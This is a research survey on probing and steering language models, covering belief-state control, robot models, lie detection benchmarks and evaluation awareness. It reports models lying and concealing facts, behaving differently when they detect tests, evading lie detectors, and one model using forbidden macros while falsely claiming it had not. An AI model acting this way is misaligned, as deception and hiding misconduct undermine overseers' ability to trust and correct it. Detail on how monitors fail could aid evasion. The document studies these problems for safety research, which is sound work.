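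Activation steering is different because a researcher who has the model's weights can overwrite every entry of a hidden state. In effect, *B* is the identity matrix, so the system always passes the test for controllability. For every text it tested, *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) found a steering vector that made a large model reproduce the text with at least 99% of the tokens right. Random strings of tokens were harder than ordinary sentences, but recovery was good for them too. However, the vectors were difficult to find, and each search started from the text the model was supposed to produce, so anyone using this method to correct an answer would already need to have the right one.

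So the limit is usually that researchers don't know which change to a hidden state will have the intended effect many layers and tokens later, and little other effect. They seldom lack access to the state itself. An engineer who runs the rank tests already knows *A*, *B* and *C*, but in a language model the counterpart of *A* is all the remaining layers, which are not linear.

A model's layers may be close enough to linear for some purposes. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that the best linear approximation to a layer stays similar across the hidden states the model reaches. The method uses these approximations to plan a push at every layer with a standard technique from control engineering, which weighs distance from the goal against the size of the push. Each push depends on the gap between a feature's measured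 value and its target value, so the readout directly affects the correction. However, the method plans only across layers and ignores how each new token affects later ones. It also needs a feature that influences the behaviour being steered.

### A test with known beliefs

To test whether accuracy matters, a researcher needs a model whose internal state has a known correct value. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) uses hidden Markov models to get one. A hidden Markov model has a state that changes at random and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose the hidden state is the weather and the tokens record whether a neighbour carries an umbrella. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the weather, but Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of rain after each token. These probabilities are called the belief state.

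Erramilli trained a small transformer on tokens from two independent hidden Markov models until it predicted the next token about as well as anyone could. The aim was to control the belief about the first process without moving the belief about the second. A linear probe recovered the first belief with an R² of about 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.)

The experiment separates four things that steering studies often change together:

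- the transformer
- the readout, which estimates the current belief
- the controller, which turns the gap between the estimate and the desired value into the size of a push
- the means of intervention, here the direction of the push

Erramilli compared ten readouts with different amounts and kinds of error, keeping everything else the same. One used only the latest token. The larger a readout's error, the further the belief ended up from its desired value, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

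The design nearly guarantees that result, since the direction already worked and the readout set the size of the push. Erramilli describes it as a necessary sanity check. Sometimes, though, the linear probe gave slightly better control than the exact answer from Bayes' rule. The controller can change only what the transformer actually represents, and the probe may track that more closely than the exact answer, which is what the transformer ought to represent. A readout that reconstructs the true state more accurately can therefore give worse control.

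A second test shows that checking only the target can miss a side effect. Erramilli used a readout that added half of the second belief to the first, and a push direction mixed in the same way. Control reduced the squared error on the first belief from 25.02 to 4.81, not much worse than the 3.56 achieved with the exact first belief and an unmixed direction. But movement in the second belief rose from 0.037 to 0.079. The test changed the readout and the direction together, so it can't show which of them caused the side effect.

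The setting is artificial, but ordinary language models also form belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They recovered the belief states with probes, and the best R² for each combination of language model and Markov model ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the belief component of the hidden states with the correct value, the predictions stayed about as good as before, whereas inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. In most combinations, a linear readout of the hidden states, trained on the correct probabilities, predicted the next token better than the model itself did. Balcells and colleagues did not test whether more accurate readouts would give better control of these models.

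### Accuracy along the push

Erramilli's follow-up, *ObserverBench* (2026), works out which errors in a readout affect control. For example, if a push can change only the first two entries of a hidden state, a wrong weight on the third entry doesn't harm control as long as the readout starts from the right value.

Suppose the quantity to control is *β·h* plus a constant, the readout estimates it as *β̂·h* plus another constant, and every push goes along one direction *d*. The readout then stays correct throughout if it is right at the starting state and *β̂·d* equals *β·d*. Errors along the thousands of directions at right angles to *d* make no difference. A probe's AUROC or R² on ordinary texts doesn't test whether *β̂·d* equals *β·d*, because it averages over all the ways texts differ.

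A controller can repeat the push and adjust its size each time to the gap that the readout still shows. With a suitable step size, this gap shrinks to zero. The true gap shrinks to

*e = e₀ − r·ê₀, where r = (β·d)/(β̂·d)*

Here *e₀* is the true gap at the start and *ê₀* is the gap according to the readout. The ratio *r* is the quantity's response to the push divided by the readout's response. If both gaps start at 1 and the quantity responds a fifth as strongly as the readout, the true gap is still 0.8 when the readout shows a gap of zero.

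If the quantity doesn't respond at all, *r* is zero and the gap stays at *e₀*, however accurate the readout was at the start. Pushing along a probe's own weights makes this failure easy to miss, because the probe's score rises whether or not the quantity changes. A readout that was accurate along *d* would stay unchanged, which would reveal the failure but not fix it.

The formula is exact only for linear systems, so Erramilli tested it on 12 small transformers, using a version that also covers controllers that stop early. Erramilli applied each push after the first of two blocks, so that it passed through the nonlinear second block, and measured how the output responded using small trial pushes in both directions. The predicted final errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ones and matched their sign in 96% of conditions. After a simple recalibration, the predictions were off by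 0.063 on average, compared with 0.302 for a prediction based only on the readout's initial error and 0.367 for one based only on how fast the readout's own gap closed.

### Accurate about the wrong quantity

A readout can also predict the effects of several interventions so that a controller can choose between them. *ObserverBench* tests this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the right continuation is Bob. The controller has to choose which attention heads to switch off so that the log-odds of Bob over Alice fall by a set amount on every prompt.

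One predictor treated each head's effect as separate, and another allowed for interactions between groups of heads. Allowing for interactions cut the error in the predicted average effects from 0.486 to 0.395, but the sets of heads the second predictor chose were no better. They missed the desired change by 1.015 on a typical prompt, compared with 1.016 for the simpler predictor.

A set's average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. A set that lowers the log-odds by 1 on every prompt has the same average as one that lowers them by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half, but only the first produces the intended effect. Even choosing by the exact averages would have identified the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

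Erramilli then trained a predictor on the size of the miss. In a new test with a desired change of 1, the miss fell from 1.093 with the predictor of averages to 0.891 with the new one. Leaving the model alone would have missed by exactly 1, so the predictor of averages did worse than no intervention. When the desired change was 0.5, leaving the model alone beat both predictors. Error correction has the same problem, since a push that raises the right answer's score on average can still disrupt more answers than it corrects.

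### Robots that choose the right grasp

The clearest success for a linear readout combined with a linear controller comes from robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most are built on a language model, so researchers can probe and steer them the same way they probe and steer language models.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) adapted observability and controllability from control theory. A feature is any measurable aspect of what the robot does, such as where it grips a mug. It is feature-observable at a layer if a single function recovers it from the hidden state for every input, and feature-controllable if a single rule for changing the hidden state brings the robot's behaviour into a target range for every input. They call the properties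 independent and report how often each holds, since neither holds exactly in practice.

Their readout is an ordinary linear probe with weights *w*. Their controller makes the smallest change that brings the probe's score into a target interval. If the score *s* is below the lower limit *m*, the change is

*h′ = h + (m − s)·w / (w·w)*

A score above the upper limit gets the matching push downwards, and a score inside the interval gets none. A fixed push would move every score by the same amount, so it could bring the average into the interval while leaving many scores outside it.

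The method was tested on π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, with 100 simulated runs of the wine bottle task and 50 runs on a real robot for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot behaved as intended. The earlier steering method sets chosen activations inside the model's layers without using a readout.

| Task | Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Prompting | Earlier steering method | Readout and controller |
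|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle | Grip the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Mug of coffee | Grip the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Blender | Pick a banana, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Oven | Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller guarantees that the probe's score lands in the interval, but not that the robot behaves as intended. The robot still gripped the bottle or the mug in the wrong place in about a quarter of runs.

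Pushes along a probe's weights often steer language models badly, but this one worked well, probably because of what the probe learned to predict. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their probes to the robot's own runs, so the probe for the mug predicts which grip the model is about to choose. This makes it more like KAPPA's prediction probe than a probe for danger in a patient's message, which predicts a fact that the model may or may not act on. The researchers had also checked that pushes along such probes changed the model's movements gradually as the strength increased. The study doesn't show how much the readout's accuracy contributed, because it never paired the same directions with a less accurate readout.

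### Reading a robot's progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, also studied π0.5 and got the opposite result for a different property. They probed for task progress, defined as the share of the time that remains until the task is finished, and separated three claims:

- Progress is weakly decodable if a probe recovers it in new runs of a familiar kind.
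- It is strongly decodable if the same probe also gives the right value after someone changes an input that progress depends on.
- It is steerable if changing the probe's reading makes the robot act as it would if the progress had really changed.

A probe on the first layer of the language model predicted the robot's progress with an R² of 0.95. But when the team changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's readings hardly changed, although the robot had made no progress with the apple. The probe was probably using only the camera images. The team then trained a probe at a later layer on examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction as intended, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

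The probe that did not respond to the instruction may still have read the model accurately. In a separate test with fruit, the team changed the target in the instruction and let the robot act, and it reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. A readout that responded correctly to the instruction would then be more accurate about the task but less accurate about what the model acts on. Erramilli's probe is another example of this difference, since it sometimes gave better control than the exact belief.

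To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues moved the first-layer hidden state along the first probe's weights, far enough to change the probe's reading by 0.2. Probes at all later layers showed no change, so the effect had disappeared almost at once. The robot's actions also stayed far from a demonstration's actions at the later stage. The test covered only one direction, at one layer and one strength, on five demonstrations. It also used a stricter standard than Buurmeijer and colleagues, who required only that the behaviour fall within a target range.

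Task progress may be a poor candidate for a single steering direction, because a robot that is 60% of the way through a task has to act differently depending on where its arm and the object are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that the same change in a robot's action can have different effects in different physical states. Its theory therefore lets the steering direction vary with the state. It also lets the probe vary with the planned action, because a controller usually needs to predict where an object will end up, not just detect where it is now.

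### When a better readout would help

Whether a more accurate readout improves control therefore depends on whether an effective push already exists. One did in one of the Pythia experiments described earlier. Partway through training, pushing the model towards the correct answer repaired about four times as many errors as pushing it towards the probe's choice, so the same kind of push could have repaired many more errors with a better probe.

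A more accurate readout does not improve control if steering is ineffective. In Liu's medical study, steering helped no more on the questions where the probe was most confident than on the others. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) compared several readouts of models that answer questions about images, and one that could identify concepts was very poor at steering towards them.

This suggests looking for an effective push before working on a better probe. Researchers can try small pushes along several directions and measure how each changes the model's behaviour on the kinds of cases they want to correct. Even a perfect probe would leave Qwen's triage replies unchanged, because nobody has yet found a push that reliably makes it flag the cases it misses.

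## What happens when the thing read is a lie or an awareness of being tested?

Nobody can directly check what a model believes or whether it has recognised a test, so researchers studying deception and evaluation awareness have to establish what a readout measures before asking whether anyone can act on it.

### What counts as a lie

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models produced. It defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and it treats whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie as the model's belief. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is therefore mistaken rather than lying.

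*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's seven datasets. In one, the model hides insider trading. Another uses a model that knows the user's gender but was fine-tuned to deny knowing it. In the hardest, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

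The definition of a lie is hard to apply. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. A model playing a company's spokesperson is especially hard to label, because the role may change what the model takes to be true.

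Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say. If a detector fails on such a model, there may have been no lie to detect. The researchers built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

Even with good labels, detectors tend to generalize poorly to kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

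### Probes that read the instruction

Researchers train many deception probes on instruction pairs. They give the model the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", after an instruction to pretend to be honest and again after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, so only the instruction differs. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's hidden states.

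Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probes' input usually didn't reveal whether the statement was true or false. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of statements 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. "Intent" may be too strong, since the labels record only what the prompt told the model to do.

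This kind of probe can work well when a lie resembles a response to such an instruction. On a dataset where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.984 with the standard instructions. On a set of known facts that models deny under pressure, it scored 0.374. Using instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those instructions after seeing how every set performed, which inflates the result.

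*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can score below chance even when the truth is easy to read. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns to read.

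With a rival, the true bit and the required answer always differ, so a probe that has learned to read the required answer will rank the true bits in reverse order. This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to lie to rivals. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, whereas a probe trained on both had 1.000. The second probe also had twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, its score shows that the model continued to represent the truth, even though the first probe's 0.006 might suggest otherwise.

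### Probes that read the wording

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid using labelled lies. They asked a model to play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its hidden states for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one to get a "persona direction". An earlier version of this direction did badly on the denials of hazardous knowledge, so they added four characters who claim not to know things they do know, and six honest counterparts.

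On Llama 3.3 70B, the extended direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across the datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes tested on datasets they had not been trained on. It also did better than these probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but worse on Qwen.

The improvement on denials came mostly from wording. In this dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while most honest replies claim to know it. Checking whether a reply contains a denial, without reading any hidden states, separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916. A direction built from the ten new characters alone flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

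Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies worded exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733.

Al Zami and colleagues then built a second direction for what the model knows. Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question, so the difference between the two groups' average hidden states can't come from the wording of the reply. On the identical denials, this knowledge direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the random range. It scored barely above that range for Qwen and inside it for Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and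 honest denials also answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the topic.

A probe can be good at ranking lies above honest replies and still fail to flag them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's denials but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary replies. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, the best detector caught 47% of the lies. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a detector with these rates would raise about 21 false alarms for every lie it caught.

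### Steering towards concealment

Al Zami and colleagues also ran a small steering test on Llama. Each of 27 role-play scenarios gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. An AI reader scored each reply 1 if it disclosed the fact, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't. The reader wasn't told which replies came from the steered model.

The push changed every hidden state after the middle layer to

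*h′ = h + 0.3·‖h‖·v*

where *‖h‖* is the length of the hidden state and *v* is a direction of length 1. With the extended persona direction, average disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The earlier persona direction lowered it by the same amount, and two random directions did not lower it. A direction from an instruction-pair probe lowered it by only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to +0.04.

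That probe and the extended persona direction detected a separate set of Llama's lies about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.977. Directions that detect lies equally well may therefore differ in how well they steer a model, although with 27 scenarios the confidence intervals for their effects overlap. Steering with the persona direction also made the replies sound like the deceptive characters, so its effect may come from their manner of speaking. The test also made a model conceal more, which is easier to do by accident than making it more honest.

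### Steering towards honesty

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 70B away from deception. Every prompt gave the model a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told it to invent a false answer (fabrication) or leave out the truth (omission). Others gave it a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to. Luikham built a mean-difference direction for each setting and subtracted it at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote. GPT-4.1 Mini rated the deception in each reply from 0 to 100.

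| Prompt | Type of deception | Unsteered | Steered with instructed direction | Steered with spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Gives a reason to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Tells the model to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Tells the model to deceive | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where it had occurred. Steering with the instructed direction made 96.55% of these answers honest, and steering with the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. Six random directions averaged 35%. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference from random steering is large.

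The 35% shows that such lies can be fragile. Luikham chose scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer once, and some of those answers may have been borderline. "Honest" also means only that the fabrication score fell below 50, so a reply that withheld the truth without inventing anything could count as a success.

This is still one of the clearest cases of a steering vector correcting bad answers, and the experiment's design helps explain why it worked. The prompt contained the true fact, so steering didn't have to supply knowledge or repair a chain of reasoning. Every scenario also needed the same change, from hiding the fact to reporting it. That makes the task more like switching the output language than fixing faulty code.

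Probes detected spontaneous deception best in the reply, but the directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt. The probes' balanced accuracy was 93.4% on the reply and only 53.0% on that prompt token, where guessing gives 50%.

Averaging may explain part of this. Other variation can hide a small difference in any one hidden state, while the average over many examples still reveals its direction. For the instructed prompts, the last token may also encode the instruction to lie. That instruction is a poor proxy for lies that nobody requested, but a good target for steering because models ordinarily act on instructions. Consistent with this, the probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed lies better than the probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones, while the instructed directions usually steered better.

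### Recognising a test without saying so

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates how safely it will behave in use. Developers usually look for this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

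Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal representations of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, with the models' outputs. For each model, they computed a direction from the mean difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

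Those two sources differ in topic, style and length, so the separation alone doesn't show that the model recognised a test. The matched prompts make it less likely, though still possible, that the direction reflects those differences.

Heidari and colleagues then generated three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and usually no better than for random directions.

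Steering along the same direction still raised the average rating, by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. In Qwen3 32B, the results were irregular and many replies were empty. Steering the opposite way could hardly lower the ratings, which were already near zero.

### How a weak predictor can be an effective handle

Part of the weak correlation comes from how rarely the models mention tests. If a share *p* of replies has a rating above zero, and we ignore the few ratings above 1, even a probe that ranked every reply perfectly would have a rank correlation of only

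*√(3p(1 − p))*

when each reply counts separately. For Olmo 3 32B, where *p* is 6.1%, the maximum is about 0.41. For Nemotron 49B, where *p* is 0.17%, it is 0.07. The highest correlation in the study, 0.188 in Qwen3 32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. That is a moderate result, though the best random direction reached 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a disconnect than they look.

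Steering can also succeed where a probe predicts nothing, because it moves hidden states much further than ordinary prompts do. Suppose a model mentions a test whenever its state along some direction exceeds 5, but ordinary prompts only produce values between 0 and 1. Those values will not predict which replies mention a test, since any mentions must have another cause. Adding 6 to the state will still make the model mention a test every time. At full strength, Heidari and colleagues' steering vector was as long as an average hidden state.

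A smoke alarm's test button is similar. Pressing it reliably sets off the alarm, but hardly any of the alarms that go off in kitchens happen because someone pressed it. The fact that the button can set off the alarm doesn't mean that it detects smoke.

The evaluation direction comes from prompts that explicitly mention an evaluator, so steering strongly along it could make the model write about evaluators whether or not it has recognised a test. The steering result shows that the direction can influence what models say, but not that models normally use it to work out their situation.

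### Making a trained model act as if deployed

To study this more cleanly, researchers train "model organisms", models whose response to a test is visible. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained one to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it treated a situation as a test and to leave them out in ordinary use. It treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards deployment made it write fewer type hints, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test.

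This shows that a vector can override a cue in the prompt. But the training deliberately linked recognising a test to a behaviour, so the experiment can't show how strong that link is in models that developed evaluation awareness without such training.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that depends less on a single cue. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. The table shows the percentage of answers containing the symbol after a system prompt told the model it belonged to this family.

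| Questions | No steering | Told it is a test | Vector towards test | Told it is not a test | Told it is deployed | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

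Plain statements that the conversation was or wasn't a test had much larger effects than the best steering vector. But the vector did better than the statement that the model was deployed on all 14 datasets. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be given a test, so saying it is deployed doesn't contradict the other evidence in the prompt.

The vector is also a second example of one that steers the model's behaviour well but predicts it poorly. As a probe for the symbol, it had a median AUROC of 0.485 across four datasets, no better than chance. On real conversations it scored 0.477, yet steering along it moved the rate of the symbol there from 14.8% up to 37.5% or down to 0.9%. The symbol was common enough in those conversations that rarity can't explain the poor prediction. The vector probably predicts poorly because it represents being told about a test, while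 the model usually recognises tests from the form of the questions.

Other readouts did only somewhat better. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, a variant of the logit lens that approximates the remaining layers with an average linear map, reached 0.717. Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, reached 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues built all of these on the original model so that the readouts couldn't learn what the symbol meant.

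The symbol captures only one kind of awareness. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like an exam question, but slightly less often where the model had suspected that a request was meant to test its behaviour, which is the kind of awareness safety researchers worry about more.

### Does steering change awareness or refusal?

Researchers have found that models refuse fewer harmful requests when steered away from evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness may have caused the original refusals, but the steering direction might also overlap with a direction for refusal. Steering would then reduce refusals whether or not the model was aware of being tested.

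Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined this objection in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. When they repeated Hua and colleagues' steering method on a benchmark of harmful tasks, refusals fell even though the model mentioned tests only slightly less often. One would expect this if the steering vector acted partly on refusal directly.

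They then ranked individual neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences in the model's reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that didn't. A neuron is a single entry in a layer's internal calculation, and each one adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream. When they held the top 5,000 neurons at their average level for the sentences that didn't mention a test, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. Holding more neurons also lowered refusals, even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, the refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when random neurons were held instead.

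To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while keeping its effect on refusal out. If holding the neurons fixed changes a layer's output by *Δ*, and *r* is the refusal direction with length 1, they applied only

*Δ − (r·Δ)r*

This leaves the output's refusal component unchanged. The model still hardly mentioned tests, but 48% to 57% of the lost refusals came back, so the refusal component accounted for that share of the decrease. The missing remarks about tests accounted for 4% to 10%, with confidence intervals that included zero. The other 39% to 47% could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other internal changes.

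The objection is therefore serious for steering experiments, but the result doesn't rule out awareness as a cause of refusals. These neurons might become active because the model recognises a test, and then push it towards refusing. The experiment shows that the same neurons contribute to both awareness and refusal, but not why they were active. Feng and colleagues also tested the overlap with refusal in only one model, and a single refusal direction per layer may miss part of what makes it refuse. Properties that usually occur together still need separate tests, because a model may encode them separately, as some do with harm and refusal.

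### Natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has used a more readable readout to audit its own models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state into a short text, and the second rebuilds the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between the original and rebuilt states small, so the text has to preserve information about the original. The rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

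One of Anthropic's safety tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the team read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method also misses cases, since on the blackmail test it found awareness less often than the model expressed it openly.

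During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic also steered the model against evaluation awareness. The team computed each steering vector as the difference between the hidden states for a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't, and applied the vectors at every layer. In three of nine evaluations, stronger steering steadily lowered both the awareness measured with the autoencoder and the awareness the model expressed. In the other six, both were already close to zero.

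The fall in the autoencoder's measure is weak evidence that the model became less aware, because the vector directly changes the hidden states that the autoencoder reads, and any readout that responds to the vector would move similarly. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. In all eleven evaluations where the team tried this, measured awareness stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were within the noise.

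The autoencoders also revealed what looked like concealment. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Anthropic's public summary describes the model as "internally thinking about how to avoid detection". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the autoencoders' texts suggest this. They also found that the texts contain many false claims about what the model has just read. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true.

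In one toy experiment, the team used such a text to correct the model's behavior. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. In the autoencoder's text for one token of the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed the reward to a penalty, converted both versions of the text back into hidden states, and added the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

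This worked without any examples of right and wrong answers, because the edit specified what should change. It relied on finding a single token that strongly encoded the reward, in a setting where the model's behaviour was brittle. The same method succeeded about half the time at changing the planned rhyme in a poem.

### Detecting a lie, changing an answer and changing a disposition

Hopkins and colleagues note that detection helps only if operators can correct what they find. For a single lie, operators could replace the answer or steer the model while it writes a new one. Luikham's results suggest that steering can work when the truth is already in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that steering can correct a lie about the model's own past actions or plans, where nobody may have a true statement to compare the new answer with.

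Steering a model to change one answer doesn't remove its disposition to lie, because steering doesn't alter the weights. Once the steering vector is removed, the same prompt can produce the same lie. Applying the vector all the time would be more like changing the disposition, but only in situations where the vector works, and it would also affect answers that were already honest. A lasting change requires altering the model itself, usually by further training, which carries its own risk. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

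Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell whether such training has worked. A model that lies less in tests may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Steering the model to act as if it were deployed is meant to distinguish these possibilities, which improves the measurement rather than the model. The steering vector therefore has to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested without directly changing its honesty or its tendency to refuse.

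## How else can a readout be used to correct errors?

An operator who cannot steer a model out of an error can still act on the readout. For instance, a hospital could send a nurse every message that the triage probe flags, whatever Qwen replied. Operators can also withhold a doubtful answer, choose among several answers, ask the model to reconsider, or train it on the readout. None of these options depends on steering the model along the probe's direction, but each has drawbacks.

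### Withholding doubtful answers

Liu's steering experiments on medical exam questions brought no reliable gain, but the model's hidden states still helped decide which answers to withhold. Liu trained a probe at layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the model had finished writing. Keeping only the highest-scoring 60% of answers raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

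The benefit is small. Out of 100 questions, the model gets about 67 right and 33 wrong. The 40 withheld answers include about 17 wrong ones, but also 23 right ones. Withholding 40 answers at random would remove about 13 wrong ones, so the probe catches only three or four more errors per hundred questions. Withholding 30% of the answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, slightly more than withholding 40% did, so most of the extra answers withheld at 40% were right.

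Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the withheld questions. If a doctor answered them, they would have to answer 40 questions to prevent 17 errors. If nobody answers them, users lose more right answers than wrong ones.

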